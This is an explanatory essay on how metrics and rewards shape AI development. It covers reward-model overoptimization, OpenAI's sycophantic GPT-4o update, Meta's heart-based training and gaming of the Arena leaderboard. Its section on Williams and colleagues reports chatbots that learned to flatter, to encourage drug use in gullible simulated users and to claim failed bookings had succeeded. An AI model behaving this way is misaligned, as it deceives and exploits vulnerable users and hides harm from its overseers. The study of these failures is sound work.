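These numbers are only an illustration, and the important unknown is whether quality and control are substitutes. If the 0.5 in the cost matrix were −0.5, work on quality would make control easier to improve, and rewarding quality alone would produce effort of (1.33, 0.67). Control would improve even though nobody measured it. Better instruction-following might work this way, since it could improve suggestions and also give writers more say in them, but a feature that writes the whole letter in one click probably doesn't.

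Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. An AI company could similarly make a separate team responsible for user control, and not tie that team's pay and promotions to the quality score. That wouldn't help if the team judged on that score could still remove the other team's features.

### An audit of existing test questions

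Haupt and colleagues used their model to examine OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice tests covering subjects such as general knowledge, everyday reasoning and mathematics. They estimated three things for the questions:

- For value, they used Shao and colleagues' survey of which tasks workers want AI to do or help with. Claude Opus 4.5 picked up to five work activities that each question drew on, from a list of 24 such as scheduling and analysing data.
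- For ease of improvement, they compared versions of a small model that had received different amounts of training, and estimated what it would cost to raise performance on each question.
- For noise, they compared eight training runs of an even smaller model, which differed only in their random starting conditions.

Few questions covered the work people most wanted AI to improve. Activities where workers welcomed both automation and assistance received only 6% of the weight when the judge considered AI working alone. Activities where they wanted little AI involvement received 27% to 29%, depending on whether the judge considered AI working alone or with a person.

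One comparison covered 317 questions, 52 of them on mathematics. For every mathematics question, there was a general-knowledge question that was at least as good on both automation and assistance and better on one.

The cost of improving performance also varied widely between questions. Training on example answers was the cheapest way to improve performance on about half of them, while more pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text, was the cheapest for 14%. The median cost for the pretraining group was 29 times that of the example-answer group. A test that counts every question equally therefore gives a lab a reason to concentrate on the cheap ones, even if the expensive ones matter more.

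The audit is better evidence that questions differ than that any particular question is bad. One question about dog tricks ranked 1,489th out of about 14,900 for ease of improvement, but its margin of error ran from 194th to 13,373rd. The example answers used in training were all about mathematics, so the estimate for a question about dogs may be a poor guide to how easily models would improve on it with suitable examples. Both sets of models were also far smaller than leading ones.

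The value scores also depended on which model judged them. When GPT-5.2 replaced Claude as the judge, its scores correlated with Claude's at 0.67 for automation and 0.50 for assistance. The low rating for mathematics was more robust, since it also appeared when two people labelled a sample of 28 questions.

A more basic limit is that the standard of value is workers' preferences. Haupt and colleagues chose this standard openly and acknowledge that it leaves out consumers, students, scientists, safety and long-term innovation. Mathematics might rank much higher if scientists' needs counted. The same formula could produce a different list of weak questions under a different standard.

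Haupt and colleagues did not calculate the best weights for OLMES. Their main model includes only one lab, although an appendix considers two competing labs. OLMES also does not involve users. Reweighting its questions could direct developers' effort towards more useful knowledge, but no set of weights could reward user control, because none of the questions measures it.

### Neglect and Goodhart's law

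In the letter example, the quality measure remains accurate. The suggestions improve, but something else is harmed. Goodhart's law describes a different problem, in which a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once people aim for it. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, and Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern later generalized it.

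Schools can have both problems. A teacher who drops creative writing to practise arithmetic may produce students who are better at arithmetic. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students the answers to a state test, which meant their scores no longer measured what they knew.

A developer can tell neglect from a failed metric by measuring the same construct in another way. If suggestion scores rise and experts who haven't seen the scores agree that the suggestions are better, the metric is still working, and the developer should look for losses in qualities it doesn't measure. If the experts see no improvement, the metric has failed. Adding a measure of user control would help with neglect, but it wouldn't fix a failed measure of suggestion quality.

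Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a metric can fail under pressure:

- **Regressional:** Choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose half of the variance in the scores of many versions is noise. In the simplest case, a version that scores 10 points above average is really only about 5 points better. This happens with every imperfect metric, but a higher score still indicates a better version.
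- **Extremal:** The link between metric and goal holds in the ordinary range and breaks outside it. A full-page letter may be better than a three-line one, but a five-page letter is not better still.
- **Causal:** The metric and the goal go together because of something else, so changing the metric directly doesn't help. Applicants with relevant experience write longer letters because they have more to say. Padding a letter doesn't add experience.
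- **Adversarial:** Someone with different aims exploits the metric. Keyword match on Freelancer.com became a weaker signal in this way once applicants had the drafting tool.

These failures differ in severity. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when pushing the metric further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the metric is wrong by a very large amount. A scorer that is rarely off by more than a point leaves little to exploit, but if it occasionally gives full marks to a terrible letter, a thorough search for high scores will find such letters.

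A flawed metric doesn't always cause harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a scorer that adds the same bonus to every answer gets every score wrong but still ranks the answers correctly. The paper also describes a case of useless optimisation, in which a defect-finding system's written instructions were revised to raise its score from an AI judge. The revised instructions copied vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change.

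*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the effects of training a legal model against a flawed reward signal. The model cited more sources, used more legal jargon and wrote answers that were 86 words longer, but its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four of its earlier errors. A user without legal training might well have thought the new answers were better.

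A metric that agrees with human ratings can still be fooled. In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu, Lu and colleagues found that AI judges agreed closely with human ratings but were easy to manipulate with changes that added no relevant information. Before training a model on a metric, developers should therefore also test whether it can be fooled.

### How far can a developer push a reward model?

Developers can't ask people to rate every answer during training, so they collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a reward model (also called a preference model) to predict the rest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model trains against a reward model for too long.

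Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people because getting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Finally, they checked the optimised answers against the gold model.

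The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's answers. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly errors in the reward model offset them. The score peaks when d reaches α / (2β), and at twice that distance the gains are gone. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve had a slightly different shape but also rose and fell.

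Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not raise it and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. In similar experiments, they had seen models produce very long answers when short ones would have been better.

This work used versions of GPT-3, but the question of how far to push is still open. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. Their answer is roughly:

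achievable gain ∝ √(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is how far the developer lets the model move from its starting point (the square of d in the earlier formula). Moving further helps when K is small. Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further changes, and more training may exploit the reward model's errors.

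Because of the logarithm, the achievable gain grows slowly as data is added. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41%, since log M doubles and √2 ≈ 1.41. The formula fitted well when Aouad and colleagues tested it with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that it flattens.

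Both experiments used a program as the gold standard, so they leave out any gap between what people choose and what is good for them. This limit, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, matters a great deal for interaction quality because users tend to rate agreement highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists wordiness and sycophantic agreement among the ways models raise a reward score without getting better. It adds that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the problem, but helps less each time. More of the same ratings would not have prevented the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update if the ratings themselves favoured agreement.

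### Should tests include people?

Developers often call a task solved when an AI system working alone beats a human working alone. Some researchers argue that this standard leads developers to build replacements for people. They share the effort model's premise that labs work on what raises their scores. When a test involves no user, a system gains little by asking useful questions, explaining its answers so that a user can check them, or helping someone learn. If developers must divide their effort between these skills and solo performance, these skills will improve slowly or get worse.

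The economic argument is that technology which makes workers more productive tends to raise wages and create new tasks, while technology which does their work for them can displace them and widen inequality. A lab that competes to match human output more cheaply is building the second kind. The proposed remedy is to measure how much more people achieve with an AI assistant than without it. For programming, researchers could give the same software problems to people alone, to an AI alone, and to people working with the AI. They would record the quality of the work, the time it took, how often people rightly rejected the AI's suggestions, and how well they programmed afterwards without help.

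The most serious reply is that a model's solo ability and its helpfulness mostly improve together. A model that can't write a good letter can't help anyone write one, and cheap tests let developers find and fix such weaknesses quickly. In the effort model, work on solo ability and work on helpfulness are complements, so rewarding one also improves the other.

Evidence is mixed on whether models that do better on solo tests also work better with people. In HALIE's quiz, the model that was most accurate alone was not always the one that helped users most, and in HumanAgencyBench, newer models were better than older ones at some interactive skills and worse at others. Developers can therefore reasonably use solo tests to reject weak models, but these tests are a poor way to choose between two strong models that people will work with.

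Another objection is that people differ in skill and effort, which makes tests with people expensive and noisy. The effort model partly supports this objection, because it gives a noisy measure less weight. But it also lowers the weight on the precise solo score, so noise does not justify relying on solo tests alone. Researchers can also reduce the noise by testing more people. If all of it comes from differences between participants, four times as many participants would cut the variance from 1 to 0.25 and raise the best weights in the letter example from (0.75, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.8). Screening early versions with simulated users would limit the cost.

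Changing the tests may affect jobs less than supporters of the change hope. Companies also buy AI to save on wages, and they would still have that reason if every benchmark tested AI working with a person. Replacement isn't always bad for workers either. Many want to hand over some of their tasks, and testing the AI alone is right for a task that nobody wants to do.

A test in which people work with an assistant can also reward the wrong thing if it scores only the finished work. Once the assistant writes better application letters than most applicants, an applicant and assistant can get the highest score together if the applicant accepts everything the assistant writes. Developers would then have a reason to discourage people from making their own changes. To avoid this, the test would need separate scores for whether people made the decisions they wanted to make themselves and for what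 they can still do without the assistant.

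## User feedback and growth targets inside companies

In April 2025, OpenAI relied on users' reactions when it trained and launched an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI published a detailed account of the update on 2 May 2025. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

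The account doesn't give the weights of the signals, but an invented example shows how a small change could matter. Suppose training adds two scores:

total = primary score + w × thumbs score

A candid answer might score 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. If the total is the primary score plus w times the thumbs score, the candid answer scores higher when w is 0.2 (0.88 to 0.86), but the flattering answer scores higher when w is 0.3 (0.94 to 0.92).

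*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring answers. For example, if 20% of the model's answers flatter the user but 40% of its highest-scoring answers do, training will increase flattery. A developer could check for this before training by scoring a sample of the model's answers.

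In OpenAI's tests before launch, the new model did well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in the launch process. It launched the model because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

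The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, a version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

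Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH prolonged conversations and praised the user too readily. Three employees said the team opened a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem outside the formal tests. But if the employees are right, some staff had identified the problem before launch, and OpenAI had more evidence than a vague feeling.

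The table combines the two accounts. The last column is partly inference, because neither account names the person who made the final decision.

| Step | What OpenAI consulted | What was missing | Who could have intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Several reward signals, including thumbs ratings | A check on whether the combined signals favoured flattery | The staff who set the weights |
| Choosing candidates | Scores for intelligence and safety | A test for sycophancy | Safety reviewers, although the tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users |
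| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, including daily returns | A measure of whether the answers served users well | The product team |
| Expert testing | Testers' impressions | A rule that their doubts could block a launch | Model Behavior could object but apparently not veto |
| Launch decision | All of the above, with most weight on users' reactions | A way to settle the conflict between users and testers | The managers who approved the launch |

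Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. A sycophancy test was feasible, since the rival developer Anthropic had built one in 2022.

An A/B test also can't reveal a fault that both versions share. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that chief executive Sam Altman wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. A new version could have beaten GG in a test and still flattered people too much.

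OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs ratings. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI also trained the model on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users' choices therefore weren't strong evidence of a more capable model, though users may have had good reasons for them, such as clearer explanations.

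### What OpenAI promised and what it aimed for

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In its May account, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over issues such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts could have stopped the release of HH.

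In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product often means it worked. It also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. A company can see in its logs who returned, but rarely whether someone had an easier conversation with their boss. Under the effort model, engineers will tend to work on whichever of these aims their managers can measure.

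The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and better at responding to people in distress. Some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message, which four employees described, linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman sent a "code red" memo asking for better speed, reliability and personalisation, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday that cites the Wall Street Journal.

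Both flattery and faster answers could bring people back, so the 5% goal doesn't prove that OpenAI went back to rewarding flattery. The company had already said in its August statement that it watched whether people returned daily. But a person who comes back with a new question counts the same toward the goal as one who can't stop talking to the chatbot.

User totals are also too coarse to reveal harm to a small group. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The weekly total would have fallen by only 0.15% if all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, and it wouldn't have changed if they had used it far more often.

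OpenAI's latest public statement of its aims is the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced this version. One of the Model Spec's five main values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

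OpenAI's updated Model Spec warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what someone really wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). For example, the model can mention that a user might regret sending an angry email, then let the user decide. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

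Listing a value in the Model Spec doesn't guarantee that it will affect a launch. The spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI launched HH. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the spec's new version. Companies face a hard choice when a model supports agency better but loses users. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-5 in 2025, when staff heard that the safer model wasn't connecting with people and got a target for daily users.

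### How a model can learn to single out some users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model trains on its users' ratings. They used simulated users, because training a model on real people's feedback in situations like these could have harmed them. The experiment worked like this:

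1. A language model wrote thousands of opening situations, such as a user telling a therapy chatbot about a temptation to take drugs.
2. A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replied to the user.
3. Another model played the user and rated the conversation.
4. Training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the process started again.

The model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds, despite earlier safety training. It encouraged drug use when users wanted approval for it. In another task, it learned to report that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because the user couldn't see the error. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions.

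At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy task so that only 2% did. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave almost everyone else appropriate advice.

In a hypothetical example, 98% of users give honest advice a thumbs-up 80% of the time and harmful encouragement a thumbs-up 5% of the time. The other 2% approve of honest advice 30% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time.

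| How the model replies | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encouraging with everyone | 5% | 90% | 6.7% |
| Encouraging only with the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Treating the two groups differently gets the highest approval. When a conversation contains signs of dependence, encouragement gets good ratings, so training makes encouragement more likely in such conversations, even if the model has no plan to manipulate anyone. Any clue that predicts how a person will rate an answer could have the same effect. Williams and colleagues got similar results without describing the users as gullible.

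In an A/B test, the version that harmed 2% of users would beat the honest one by 1.2 percentage points. Standard tests might also miss the harm. When Williams and colleagues ran existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model that targeted 2% of users, it scored no worse than before training.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved test scores but barely reduced the harm in the therapy task, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

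The main weakness is that Williams and colleagues assumed how simulated users would rate answers, and they accept that some of the ratings were unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do if a small group rewards harmful answers, but not how large such a group is among real users. Cheng and colleagues' experiments make it plausible that many people reward milder flattery. Paid raters offer some protection, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer and can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

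### What Meta found with real users

Meta has trained on feedback from real users and tested the results in its products. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can add to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets one. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had:

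| Version | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% |

The changes are relative, so a 28% increase means roughly 1.3 hearts per thousand messages instead of one. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. Its helpfulness score fell, more so with the higher weight, and its safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which seems generous, although the moderate version lost little helpfulness.

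When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot too strongly to earn hearts from users, it kept adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, but adding a goodbye doesn't make the conversation better. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a causal failure.

Meta's goals are more explicit for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, define their goal as increasing the breadth and depth of engagement, which they measure over a week:

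breadth = average share of days on which a user was active

depth = total activity / number of users who were active at all

Depth can rise when people leave. Suppose ten users send 200 messages in a week, a depth of 20 messages per user. If the five least active users, who sent four messages each, leave and the other five still send 180 in total, depth rises to 36. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

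Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch increased both breadth (by up to 8.8%) and depth (by up to 19.4%). The exception was version 12, which barely changed breadth and reduced depth by 2.9% in the live test. Yet on ordinary users' conversations, a reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too heavily for the reward model's scores, a problem similar to the one Gao and colleagues had seen in their experiments. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

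Meta caught this failure because it could compare the reward model with what users did. It has no similar check on engagement. If people spent more time with a character and were worse off for it, both measures would still show an improvement.

Nie and colleagues also judged thumbs ratings unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tend to rate the chatbot's final answer but not its clarifying questions, so a model trained on thumbs learns to give long answers instead of asking. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Meta still uses predicted thumbs-ups to help select training examples, but not as a reward signal in reinforcement learning.

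The two companies' stated aims differ partly because their products differ. OpenAI says it wants people to finish a task and get back to their lives, while people talk to Meta's characters largely for entertainment. A long chat with a character may be a sign of enjoyment, as a high message count was in HALIE's crosswords. Pursuing engagement didn't make the characters less obedient. The share of cases in which they broke their creators' instructions fell from 26.6% in an early version to 5.8% in a later one, partly because raters also marked and corrected these violations. But a one-week test is too short to detect growing dependence.

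Laws have so far regulated particular practices more than companies' targets. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An earlier draft would also have restricted reward tactics that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation, including exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. A regulator might struggle to prove a violation if a model behaves this way with only 2% of its users.

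### When a return visit is evidence of value

Companies have good reasons to count return visits. People who come back have already tried the product and could have gone elsewhere. They have also had time to find out whether the last answer worked, unlike someone who rates it straight away. Usage logs also cover every user, while very few people press a rating button.

Return visits also contain information that ratings lack, so a developer can't substitute one for the other. Han and colleagues compared new users' ratings on their first day with whether they were still active in their second week. When the share of thumbs-ups was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 5% higher. That would raise a 50% chance of staying to about 51.2%.

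People sometimes keep using things that are bad for them. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a developer who took frequent use as a sign of benefit would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT was helping these users most.

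*Position* (2026), which argues for designing language models around users' well-being, describes more extreme cases. People who were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them kept talking to an assistant that affirmed their delusions, and each new message would have counted as engagement.

A return visit is better evidence of value under these conditions:

- The user has seen the result of the last visit, for example whether the code ran.
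- The user can easily leave. A visit says less if an employer requires the tool or if a rival can't import the user's saved history.
- The user has a new need. Asking about the same worry for the fifth time suggests that the first four answers didn't help.
- The user would approve of the habit on reflection. A developer can find out by asking a sample of frequent users a month later whether they are glad of the time they spent.

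The reason a user returns to an AI tool matters. An applicant who asks a letter-writing assistant for a tenth job letter may love the tool, or may need another letter because the first nine didn't lead to an interview. The developer could find out by asking returning applicants whether their last letter led to one.

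## Public rankings as targets

Someone choosing a letter-writing assistant can't see the ratings and return visits that its developer tracks, but they can see public rankings. Investors and rival developers can see them too, so companies have a reason to aim for a high rank as well as good internal numbers. The best-known ranking comes from Arena, a voting site that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena.

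### How Arena works and why rank matters

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model and lists only models that the public can use. Developers can also enter unreleased models under other names, collect votes on them, and then decide which one to release. Arena shows some models more often than others. Haghtalab and colleagues explain that Arena originally favoured the pairs that would most reduce uncertainty about the scores. In 2025, however, the company said it showed the best models more often to give visitors better answers.

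The leading models have similar ratings. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model beat the 20th in 58% of votes. That is a gap of about 56 rating points, or an average of 3 per place. Few users would notice such a small difference between adjacently ranked models, but first place on Arena is a much better advertisement than fourth.

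Hays and colleagues cite evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies treat such rankings as a credible sign of quality. The company behind Arena was worth $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to Haghtalab and colleagues. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) compares Arena scores with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the text in the paper's data. People may have picked those models because they were good, so this doesn't prove that a high rank by itself brings customers.

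### The dispute over private tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models and could then publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and that they began investigating because the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models too rarely.

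Companies also got very different amounts of data. Each vote on a company's model can give the company a real user's request and a judgement of the answer. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

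To find out how useful Arena data was, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The company disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*:

| Criticism | The company's reply |
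|---|---|
| An unstated policy lets selected companies test many private variants | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any company can test as many variants as the site has room for. Arena helped Cohere test nine in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI |
| Choosing the best variant can add 100 points or more | That figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of noise. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes arrive |
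| Identical copies of a model got different scores | The scores were 1,069 and 1,054, with margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points, so they are consistent with equal quality |
| Open-source models get only 8.8% of the data | The share is 40.9% if open-weight models count |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't apply to votes on Arena |
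| Large companies' models appear more often | Arena shows the best models more often, whoever made them |

The disagreement about open models is mostly about definitions. The paper's second version gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%, which is close to the company's figure. The reply is also right that a gain on ArenaHard may not carry over to human voters, although the second version does state that the gain was on ArenaHard.

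The reply doesn't deny that Meta tested 27 variants or that companies could keep most of their scores private. A rule that lets everyone test as many variants as they like still favours companies that can afford to build dozens. Cohere's nine tests are weak evidence of equal treatment, because Singh and colleagues say Cohere had done no private testing before entering variants for their study.

The researchers asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time per company. LMArena chose milder changes. It planned to state that every company may test several variants, to mark retired models clearly, and to label a new score provisional if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. The label would stay until the released model had 2,000 new votes. Private testing was still available in March 2026, according to Hays and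 colleagues.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company tests several equally good variants. If each receives 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, chance typically moves its win rate by about 1.6 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, each percentage point changes the score by about 7 points, so the typical error is about 11 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, the typical error is about 6 points.

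A single variant is as likely to be unlucky as lucky, so its score is right on average. But if the company publishes only the highest score, it will usually publish a lucky one:

| Variants tested | Average inflation with 1,000 votes each | Average inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
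| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The last figure is close to Arena's own estimate of 11 points. The company called the effect minimal, but adjacent places are 3 points apart on average, so 11 points amounts to almost four places.

New votes reduce the inflation, but more slowly if the old votes still count. If the best of 27 variants keeps its 3,000 test votes and gains 2,000 new ones, three fifths of the inflation remains, or about 8 of the original 13 points. If Arena counted only the new votes, the inflation would disappear. This would be a simple remedy, and companies could still use private tests to find their best model.

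Real variants also differ in quality, so a company that picks the one with the highest score usually gets a better model as well as a score inflated by luck. LMArena fairly makes this point in defence of private testing. The point justifies letting companies choose between variants, but not publishing the inflated score.

Rankings inflate the top score even when nobody hides anything, because the top score is the highest of many noisy results. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. The top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the two leaders tied at 79.2%, about 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points. Thirteen of the 173 models were too close to separate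 reliably, so a company buying a programming assistant could reasonably choose among them on price.

### Should companies rank their own models?

A company can also benefit from luck by publicly entering the same model more than once. If ten companies each enter one model, and the models are equally good, each company has a 10% chance of coming first. If one company enters five copies instead, there are 14 entries and its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, Hays and colleagues found that entering one extra copy moved some models up seven places or more.

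They propose that each company submit a ranking of its own models. Arena would calculate scores as usual, then lower a model's score if it was above that of any model the company had ranked higher. Suppose a company enters identical copies A and B and ranks A first. If A scores 1,490 and B scores 1,510, B's score drops to 1,490. If A scores 1,510 and B scores 1,490, nothing changes. In both cases the company's best score is A's, so entering B gives the company no second chance at a higher score, and Arena doesn't need to know which models are copies.

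Companies may not know which of their models is best, but private tests can help them find out. They may also have a reason to lie about the order. Suppose a company has a closed model that is slightly better than its open-weight one. If it ranks them truthfully and the closed model scores low by chance, the open-weight model's score falls too, which could cost it first place among open-weight models. Hays and colleagues suggest removing this incentive by applying the rule separately within each published ranking. In another version, Arena would ignore the company's order once the votes clearly separated two models.

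None of this protects a ranking against dishonest voters. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested manipulation on a set of Arena votes covering 55 models. They raised models by up to 20 places by manipulating votes alone, and by up to 45 places when they combined this with other methods.

### Competing on training for the test

A company can also raise its score by training on the test task, which means preparing a model for the kind of questions and grading that a test uses. This is different from giving the model the test's answers, and few tests forbid it. But it makes scores harder to interpret, since a model may rank higher only because its developer prepared it more.

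Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, describe this competition as a game:

1. The designer of the test announces a protocol, including how much training on the test task, if any, every model will get before it is scored.
2. Each developer decides how much extra training of this kind to do. Developers know how capable all the models are, but the designer doesn't.
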